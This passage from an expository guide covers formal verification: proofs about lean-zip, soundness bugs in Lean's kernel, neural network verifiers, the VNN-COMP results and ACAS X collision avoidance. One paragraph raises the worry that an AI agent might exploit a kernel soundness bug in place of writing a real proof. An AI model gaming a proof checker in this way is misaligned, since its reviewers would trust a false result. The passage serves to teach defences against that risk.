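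Teams can avoid the translation by proving theorems about the compiled code, as in the study of 123 libraries, or by writing the program in the proof assistant's own language. Ten AI agents took the second approach with the compression program lean-zip, writing both the program and its proofs in Lean. One theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original.

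kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip in 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had Claude attack it with fuzzers and other bug-finding tools. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. But they did find two bugs elsewhere:

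- The runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, had a buffer overflow. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could wrap round to a tiny number, much like the sum in the badly written refund gate. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had this bug.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted the size stated in the file, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

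The proofs seem to have worked, since the attack broke the code around the verified code but not the verified code itself. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern in distributed systems nine years earlier. AI agents have since made lean-zip faster, and its proofs make this safer because Lean rechecks them after every change. In one test Lorica describes, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77. Such measurements are still necessary because a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem about compressing and decompressing.

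An assumption written into a theorem can also conceal a bug. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. In October 2025 its makers announced that they had formally verified 62 instructions. The system later failed the standard test for one of them, the jump instruction JALR, because it did not set the last bit of the computed address to zero.

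The theorem about JALR assumed that the computed address was a multiple of four. The last bit of such an address is always zero, so the missing step makes no difference. The proof was valid, but it excluded the cases in which the instruction went wrong. According to a comment in the source code, a newer version of the system would make the assumption provable. The practical damage may be small, because compilers almost never produce the addresses that cause the failure. An ordinary test found the error that the proof had excluded, and anyone who had read the theorem's assumptions would have known where to test.

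### The checker

The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the proof, along with the software and hardware it runs on. Lean's kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, and for years people found very few serious bugs in it. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year. They also began to write more and longer proofs, which led people to worry that an agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of finding a real proof. A brief wave of bug reports followed for Lean's kernel, other programs that check Lean proofs, and other proof assistants.

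The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Since everything follows from a false statement, one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem. The Lean project's release notes list these fixes, starting with The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026):

| Release | Who found the bugs | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | One bug, which did not affect people who checked proofs with comparator |
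| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | One bug, which did affect them |
| 10 August | Mainly Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with a security AI | Several bugs, at least one of which affected them |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Three bugs, two in the kernel and one in the runtime |

Kumar's bug attracted the most attention because it came with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Kumar published the false proof on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short example and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released the corrected version the same day. The kernel had failed to check part of one kind of data-type definition.

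Rocq, which checked the proofs about the 123 libraries, has had soundness bugs too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) traces several of them to how Rocq's kernel handles recursive functions and pattern matching.

Lean's main defence is to have several independently written kernels check the same proof. If different people wrote them in different languages, they are unlikely to share a bug. This defence did not stop the Collatz proof, which also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Lean's own kernel and nanoda had different bugs, and the proof happened to get past both. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

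Paulson argues that independent checking is not worthwhile, since Lean has to store complete proofs to allow it, which takes a lot of memory. Two days after the Collatz fix, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He would prefer smaller kernels. Isabelle and HOL Light construct recursive functions and data types outside the kernel, from a few basic principles, so mistakes in those constructions cannot make the system unsound.

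Later evidence partly answers him. De Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda caught every programming mistake Selsam had found in the Lean kernel up to then. In September, however, nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). A second kernel also helps less if it copies the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the design. Independent kernels therefore catch bugs, but they offer less protection than one might expect from their number. Lean's developers seem to accept part of Paulson's other point, since they are also working on simpler kernels.

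A stronger remedy is to verify the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a Lean kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem guarantees that con-leche never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided the set theory used in the argument is consistent. Con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

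This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to affect both versions in the same way. Since October, Lean users have been able to run a single command to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. When the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help confirm it.

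The program that displays the result can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 putting check marks next to a few lines of nonsense. While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the company had found a flaw in Lean's low-level code for handling text. The flaw was not in the kernel's logic, and the developers have fixed it.

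For the refund agent, the checker is probably the shop's smallest concern. Triggering the soundness bugs in the table required input deliberately built to make the kernel accept an invalid proof, and Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. Mistakes in specifications, by contrast, are common even when nobody intends to deceive. A shop that accepts proofs from an AI should still recheck them with a second kernel, because this takes almost no extra effort. No number of kernels can rule out faulty hardware, which was part of Fetzer's objection.

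### Questions to ask about a "verified" agent

Suppose a vendor offers the shop a refund agent and describes it as formally verified. The shop should ask:

1. What exactly is the theorem? The vendor should be able to show the formulas for both rules and say whether an identity check covers one order or all of a customer's orders. If there is no theorem about justified refunds, an agent that refuses everybody would also count as verified.
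2. Does the proof fail when it should? The vendor can swap in the faulty gate, which ignores earlier refunds. If the proof of Rule 2 still succeeds, the formula is wrong.
3. What does the theorem assume? The list should include that the payment service pays each refund once and that nobody else refunds the same orders. The shop then has to find out whether this is true of its own payment service and staff.
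4. How did the code get into the proof? If a language model wrote the formal version, the shop should ask how the vendor compared it with the real harness, and whether the comparison included a second refund request during an unfinished payment.
5. Which parts did nobody verify? These will normally include the language model, the connection to the payment service and the runtime. The identity check also belongs on the list, since a thief may pass it.
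6. Which programs checked the proof, and in which versions? "Lean" is not a sufficient answer if the vendor used a version from before the fixes of 2026.
7. Does the proof apply to the version the shop will run? If the vendor has since added partial refunds in a second conversation, the old theorem is about a different agent.

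## Verifying neural networks

The proofs about the refund gate hold whatever calls the language model makes, so they don't depend on its decisions. Verifying a learned component's code doesn't help prove that its decisions are good. To run a neural network, a program multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, which normally come from training, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this for every layer. Someone could prove in Lean that the program does this arithmetic correctly. The theorem would hold for a network that detects fraudulent refund claims, one that approves them, and one filled with random numbers, because all three can run on the same program with different weights.

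A useful theorem therefore has to be about one particular set of weights. The handwritten proof about the refund gate had four cases, each with an obvious reason, but there is no obvious reason for each weight in a network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) consider manual reasoning about large networks impossible because people cannot make sense of their structure. Programs therefore do almost all of the verification.

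### A question about every input in a region

Suppose the shop trains a small network to score refund claims for fraud risk, and the harness sends any claim that scores 0.5 or more to an employee. The network's inputs are the amount, the days since the purchase and the customer's number of earlier refunds. The shop doesn't want to bother good customers over small sums, so it wants to know whether every claim of up to $20, made within 30 days of the purchase by a customer with no earlier refunds, scores below 0.5.

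Most questions that verifiers can answer have this form. For a network N, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to prove or refute:

`∀ x ∈ X. N(x) ∈ Y`

The region is usually a box, meaning a range for each input. Like the solver that checked the refund gate, the verifier searches for a counterexample, here an input in X whose output is outside Y. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

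For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. The region contains every image that differs only slightly from a chosen one, and the acceptable outputs are those that give the correct label. Other properties compare two inputs. For example, the shop might require that one more past refund never lowers the risk score.

### Bounds and splitting

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

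`ReLU(z) = max(0, z)`

A ReLU is active when it outputs its input z and inactive when it outputs 0. It is linear in either mode, so the whole network is linear once the mode of every unit is fixed. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into regions and a single linear formula gives the output within each region.

Here is a very small network, with one input x between −1 and 1:

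`y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)`

The output is −x on the left half and x on the right half, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that y ≤ 1.5.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each unit in turn. Since x and −x are both in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 2], which doesn't prove the claim. The calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, although x would have to be both 1 and −1. The interval analysis of the refund gate rejected a correct program for the same reason.

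The verifier can make progress by splitting the region at x = 0:

| Region | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x in [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |

Both halves stay below 1.5, so the claim holds for the whole region. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds for a region, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the region and tries again on each part. Verifiers usually also search for counterexamples by repeatedly nudging an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, this search would soon have found that x = 1 breaks it.

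Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. An image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel barely tightens the bounds. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers usually pick a ReLU that could be in either mode and treat the active and inactive cases separately. In the small example, the two kinds of split are equivalent because both units change mode at x = 0.

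### Linear bounds

Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. Linear bound propagation describes each unit with straight lines instead of a fixed range. When z is between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

`y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1`

The x cancels because both bounds are written in terms of the same input. The verifier has proved the exact maximum without splitting anything.

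For the lower bound, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every slope α from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves the slopes step by step, using the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. It also accounts for each split when it recalculates the bounds, and runs these calculations on graphics processors for speed.

Even the best slopes can leave a gap. Take this function, again for x between −1 and 1:

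`ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)`

The function rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. With a slope of 0.25 for the second unit, linear bounds prove that the function is at most 0.75, and no other slope gives a tighter bound. Splitting the input range at x = 0 tightens the bound. On the left half, both units output 0. On the right half, the first unit outputs x, and a slope of 0.5 for the second unit gives a bound of exactly 0.5. The leading verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

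### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues used SMT solving to verify neural networks. They started with the simplex method, a standard algorithm that finds a solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities or shows that there is none. Simplex can't represent a ReLU, which is made of two linear pieces. A solver could run simplex on every combination of active and inactive units, but this is practical only for very small networks.

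Their algorithm, Reluplex, puts off these choices. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. To prove that y stays below 1.5 in the small network, it looks for a solution with y ≥ 1.5. The search might go like this:

1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 1.5.
2. The first unit's input, x, is still 0 and doesn't match that output, so Reluplex raises x to 1.5.
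3. Now x is above its limit of 1. Reluplex lowers x and the first unit's output to 1, so the second unit would have to output 0.5. But the second unit's input is −1, so its output should be 0.
4. As repairs keep causing new conflicts, Reluplex splits on the first unit. If the unit is active, x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and y = x ≤ 1. If it is inactive, y = −x ≤ 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so there is no solution.

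In this example Reluplex had to split anyway, but in larger networks it can often avoid splitting on most units. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller. Earlier specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, while Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units.

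### The worst case

The small example extends to n inputs, each between −1 and 1 and each with its own pair of ReLUs. The output y is the sum of all the pairs, and the claim is that y ≤ n + 0.5, which for one input is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bounds add 1 to the total for each input whose sign is known and 2 for each input whose sign is unknown. A single input of unknown sign therefore raises the bound to n + 1, and the proof fails. If the verifier splits each input at zero, it has to check all 2^n combinations of signs, which is about a million for 20 inputs and about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

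Linear bounds prove this claim immediately because they limit each pair to 1. But probably no method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An algorithm that always solved this problem quickly would also quickly solve many other hard problems, including the satisfiability of logical formulas, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

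The connection with logic is easy to see. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are false and c is true. The following unit outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other:

`ReLU(c − a − b)`

A network can have one such unit for each condition in a formula and add up their outputs. Some combination of zeros and ones makes the total 0 exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A method that could always tell quickly whether such a network can output 0 could therefore also tell quickly whether any such formula can be satisfied.

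NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how verifiers perform on networks that people actually train.

### The annual competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured this since 2020. In each task, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing. The organisers scaled the points so that every group of related tasks counted equally, and ran the tools on equally priced cloud computers. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a working counterexample.

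The main part of the 2025 competition had 2,699 tasks in 16 groups:

| Place | Tool | Tasks solved | Share | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 95.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 90.3% | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,092 | 77.5% | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | CORA | 1,872 | 69.4% | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,101 | 40.8% | 0 | 19 |
| 6 | nnenum | 1,596 | 59.1% | 0 | 0 |
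| 7 | SobolBox | 1,439 | 53.3% | 55 | 437 |

The organisers scored the results twice. The official ranking and the numbers of solved tasks use the exact check, which counted a counterexample only if it broke the property when the organisers ran it on their own computers. The other check also counted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to a millionth.

α,β-CROWN's winning score of 95.4% makes the problem look easier than it is, because 1,080 of the tasks involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and it solved all of them. It solved 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 tasks, which involved larger image classifiers. The team that set the CIFAR-100 tasks had already removed the images that basic linear bounds could handle.

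*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gives the results announced in Lisbon in July. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (93.8%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92.1%), followed by PyRAT with 79.4% and NeuralSAT with 78.2%. Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

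One entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It searched for counterexamples and computed linear bounds but never split a region, and it still solved 46% of the tasks. It solved 149 of the 150 malware classifier tasks but couldn't prove any of the CIFAR-100 properties. α,β-CROWN, which does split regions, proved 127 of them.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as α,β-CROWN's 2026 results show:

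| Networks | Parameters | Input region | Tasks | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | A ring-shaped set of flight states | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | One image, with each pixel value changed by at most 1 to 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
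| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | One view, with camera movements such as 0.01 mm | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | One photo, with anything from one pixel to all pixels changed | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The largest network has half a million times as many parameters as the smallest, but each of its 18 tasks covers only slight changes to a single photo. Within such a small region, most ReLUs stay in the same mode, so few need to be split into cases. The drone network is tiny, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than 9 of its 80 tasks.

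Many of the properties were false. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks in either year, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 tasks. These counterexamples are useful because a carmaker would want to know that such small changes can make a network misread a sign.

### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports a proof outputs only that the property holds. The organisers usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors may go undetected.

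SobolBox tests a network thoroughly but does not prove that a property holds. It samples many inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if all the outputs it found are within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence classifiers in 2025, it reported that 816 properties held, and the check with tolerance found 403 of these answers wrong.

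Tools designed to produce real proofs also made mistakes. The 2025 competition included 50 tasks that all had hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof for these tasks was probably the result of a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The official scoring gave them points for all 30, and only the check with tolerance penalised them.

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks on two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's score could be due to a breakthrough or a bug, and the results can't show which, because the people who set the tasks had removed most of those with counterexamples. ACT did give ten wrong answers on other networks.

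In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as a proof assistant's kernel does. Until then, running a second verifier is a sensible precaution, and it may also solve tasks that the first cannot. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best tools complement one another and that none is consistently ahead. In one category of the 2022 competition, nnenum solved many tasks that the verifier PeregriNN could not, and vice versa.

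### Robustness near chosen inputs

A proof of local robustness covers a small region around one input. A network can be robust around every image in a test set and still fail on the next image from the camera, which will almost certainly be outside all of those regions. Robustness also does not imply accuracy. A network that gives every image the same label is as robust as possible, because its answer never changes, but it is useless for telling images apart.

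Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained specifically to make robustness easy to prove. One network labels 83.5% of 10,000 small test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the label stays correct when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by up to 2. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, labels only 57.2% of the images correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%. Training for larger changes therefore made the network much less accurate, even though a person would hardly notice a change of 8.

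When a network has a few inputs with a clear meaning, a proof can cover every input that could occur. In one group of competition tasks, the verifier must determine whether a safety property holds in every state of a simple control system with two to six variables. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 tasks, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. The shop's risk network has only three inputs, so the shop could verify it for every possible claim.

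Such a proof still covers only one output at a time. When a network steers a vehicle, each output affects the next input, so small errors can build up over many steps. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) presents the results of a separate competition for networks used as controllers in such feedback loops.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A carmaker would like to prove that its network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. This property has the right logical form, but the region X would have to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which nobody can define with a formula over pixel values. With such a formula, the carmaker could detect pedestrians directly and wouldn't need the network. The shop has the same problem with fraud. It can specify claims of up to $20, but it has no formula for a dishonest claim.

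People therefore define regions indirectly, for instance by starting from an example that a person has labelled. In a competition task on object detection, the network has to keep recognising the same object when the pixels of one image change slightly. The proof doesn't cover whether the label is correct, for example whether an object labelled as a pedestrian really is one.

Another way to specify the images is to generate them with a second network. In one group of tasks, a generator produces an image of a road with a car at a given distance, and another network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the given distance for every generator setting within a certain range. This covers much more varied images than changing single pixels does, but the generator becomes part of the trusted base, and the proof doesn't cover a car in fog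 if the generator never produces one.

Verification of the sentence classifiers uses a similar method. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the researchers generated variants with typos and different wording, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all the lists. A proof covers the whole box, but a wording that nobody generated could fall outside it. Most points in the box do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not correspond to one either.

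### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers reason about a network as if it computed with real numbers, while computers round nearly every result. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Now consider this network, for x between 0.9 and 1:

`y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216`

With real numbers, y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y ≥ 0.5. On a computer that uses 32-bit numbers, y is 0 for every input in the region, so the running network violates the property even though the theorem is true.

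Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so their rounding errors are usually tiny. But the errors accumulate over many operations and depend on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the hardware and software. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another.

The organisers' new rules for 2026 require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region, and a fixed version of standard software computes the output. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline results reproducible but can't determine which answer is right on every computer.

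Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. If it rounds an upper bound of 1.50000001 down to 1.5, it may "prove" a false claim. To avoid this, a verifier can round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, but they do not extend this claim to graphics processors, which the fastest tools rely on.

For the risk network, the shop can leave a margin for rounding error. If it needs every score in the region to stay below 0.5, it can use the verifier to prove that the scores stay below 0.49. It also needs to show that rounding in the software and hardware it uses always adds less than 0.01.

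## Aircraft collision avoidance verified both ways

An aircraft collision avoidance system makes a new calculation every second, whereas a risk score takes only one calculation. The best-studied example is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, an earlier system for large aircraft. Researchers have examined closely related versions of ACAS X with a proof assistant, with automatic verifiers and with both together.

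ACAS X is an agent in the sense used here. It estimates the position and speed of its own aircraft (the ownship) and of another aircraft (the intruder), chooses an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and gives it to the pilot. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Below, "collision" means a near mid-air collision.

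The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process rather than writing rules for choosing advisories. They set a large penalty for a collision and a small one for each alert. A computer then calculated a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid, and the system looks up these scores in flight. The designers penalised alerts because pilots would not accept constant interruptions, but doing so sacrifices some safety.

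### A region that people proved safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when an advisory is certain to prevent a collision. They used KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The decisions here are the advisories. For an intruder in level flight, three differential equations describe the motion:

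`r′ = −c,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a`

The horizontal distance r shrinks at a constant closing speed c. The intruder's height above the ownship, h, falls as the ownship climbs at rate v, and the pilot controls the acceleration a. The model assumes that neither aircraft turns and that the intruder never changes its climb rate. It also assumes that the pilot starts to comply with the advisory within a fixed delay and with at least a minimum acceleration. The pilot may otherwise fly freely, for example by climbing faster than required.

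Suppose the two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, and the ownship's pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The slowest compliant response is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity for 3.1 seconds, which gains 39 feet, and then climb at exactly 25 feet per second. Every other compliant response takes the ownship at least as high. The slowest response gains 100 feet in 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

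The safe region of an advisory contains all the intruder positions for which this argument works. If height(t) is the height gained after t seconds of the slowest response, a climb advisory is safe when:

`∀ t ≥ 0. |r − c·t| > 500 ∨ h < height(t) − 100`

The time needed for the climb depends heavily on the assumptions about the pilot. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the climb needs 10.6 seconds instead of 5.6. If the pilot might accelerate downwards at 0.5 g during those five seconds, the climb needs almost 45 seconds.

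By the theorem, no collision ever happens if the system issues only advisories whose safe region contains the intruder. It covers encounters of any length, with any number of advisories. The safe region works as an invariant, like the condition that the refund gate preserves.

Most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic, because the automatic procedure for formulas about real numbers is very slow with many variables, and these formulas had 18. Jeannin and colleagues first tried to prove the theorem with explicit formulas for the region's boundary, which consists of parabolas and straight lines. They found it much easier to prove the theorem for the version with "for all t" and then show that the two versions are equivalent. They still needed the explicit version because a computer can evaluate it quickly.

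### Conflicts with the real tables

They evaluated it at all 648 billion situations stored in a development version of the ACAS X tables. This took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. A situation counted as a conflict if the table's advisory failed the safety condition while another available advisory passed it.

In one conflict, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If the ownship keeps climbing, it will pass about 560 feet above the intruder in 20 seconds. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once will end up about 32 feet below the intruder, which is a collision unless a later advisory prevents it. The ACAS X team had independently found this problem in simulations and was correcting it.

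About 15 billion of the 196 billion situations with no earlier alert were conflicts. The designers considered many of these conflicts false alarms, since ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it if the aircraft keep getting closer. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about advisories that are already safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. With this condition, conflicts fell to between 32 million and 899 million out of 648 billion, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

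Even these conflicts are not all dangerous, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The comparison also covers only grid points, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. The researchers therefore call it a thorough test of the tables rather than a verification. They did prove that the regions are safe, whichever system uses them.

### Ten properties of the networks

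ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table took up more than 2 GB, a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate an early version of the table in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Its five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

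A network does not reproduce its table exactly, so it needs its own verification. The older method of simulating 1.5 million encounters could miss errors between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, their solver for such networks, to check ten properties in 2017:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 h |
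| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 h |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 h |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is as expected in one particular region | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 h each |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
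| 8. With large vertical separation and after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 h |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed an error that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the property. They also point out that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed to be sound.

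None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft stay apart. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A network could satisfy this and still advise a strong left turn a second later, once the intruder has left the region the property covers. An aircraft that kept alternating between the two would fly almost straight ahead. The property also does not guarantee that the right turn is sharp enough. Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires analysing the closed loop, in which the advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position changes the advice.

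### Proving the closed loop safe

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for two systems of their own because parts of ACAS X were not public. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The VerticalCAS networks gave the same advisory as their table 94.9% of the time.

The method resembles model checking, but uses small regions called cells in place of single states:

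1. Divide the possible situations into cells, each with a small range of values for every input.
2. Use a network verifier to list all the advisories that the network could give in each cell.
3. For each of these advisories, calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later.
4. Repeat the third step from every reachable cell until a collision appears or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

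The calculation allows any advisory listed for a cell to occur anywhere in that cell, so it includes some impossible movements. A collision it finds may therefore be a false alarm, as in abstract interpretation.

VerticalCAS needed 653,600 cells. Listing the advisories took 52.5 million verifier queries but only 5.5 hours of processor time, because each query covered a tiny region. For an intruder in level flight, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the proof also covers all later times. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6.

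When the pilot took three seconds to react, the analysis found many possible collisions. If the intruder is slightly above the ownship, the network advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the ownship has passed above the intruder, the network reverses its advice, and the pilot again responds late. Adding a rule that prevents a second reversal fixed this without retraining the network.

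Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but it failed when turn rates could vary even slightly. Networks retrained to alert more readily could tolerate variations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they gave more alerts. The proof also failed with position errors of 5%, and when the intruder was as fast as the ownship.

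### Finding collisions in the prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the 45 prototype networks and reached the opposite result. They worked backwards from collisions. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept the positions from which the network would have given the necessary advisory, and repeated the process. If they got back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they had found an encounter that ends in a collision.

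To make this feasible, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks. They could then run the network on each rounded input without analysing its layers. A collision found this way might occur only in the rounded system, so they rounded more and more finely until they found collisions in the original system.

| | HorizontalCAS | ACAS Xu prototype |
|---|---|---|
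| Result | Proved safe | Collisions found |
| Networks | 40, trained for the study | 45, from the early prototype |
| Ownship speed | 200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 185 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's path | Straight | Straight |
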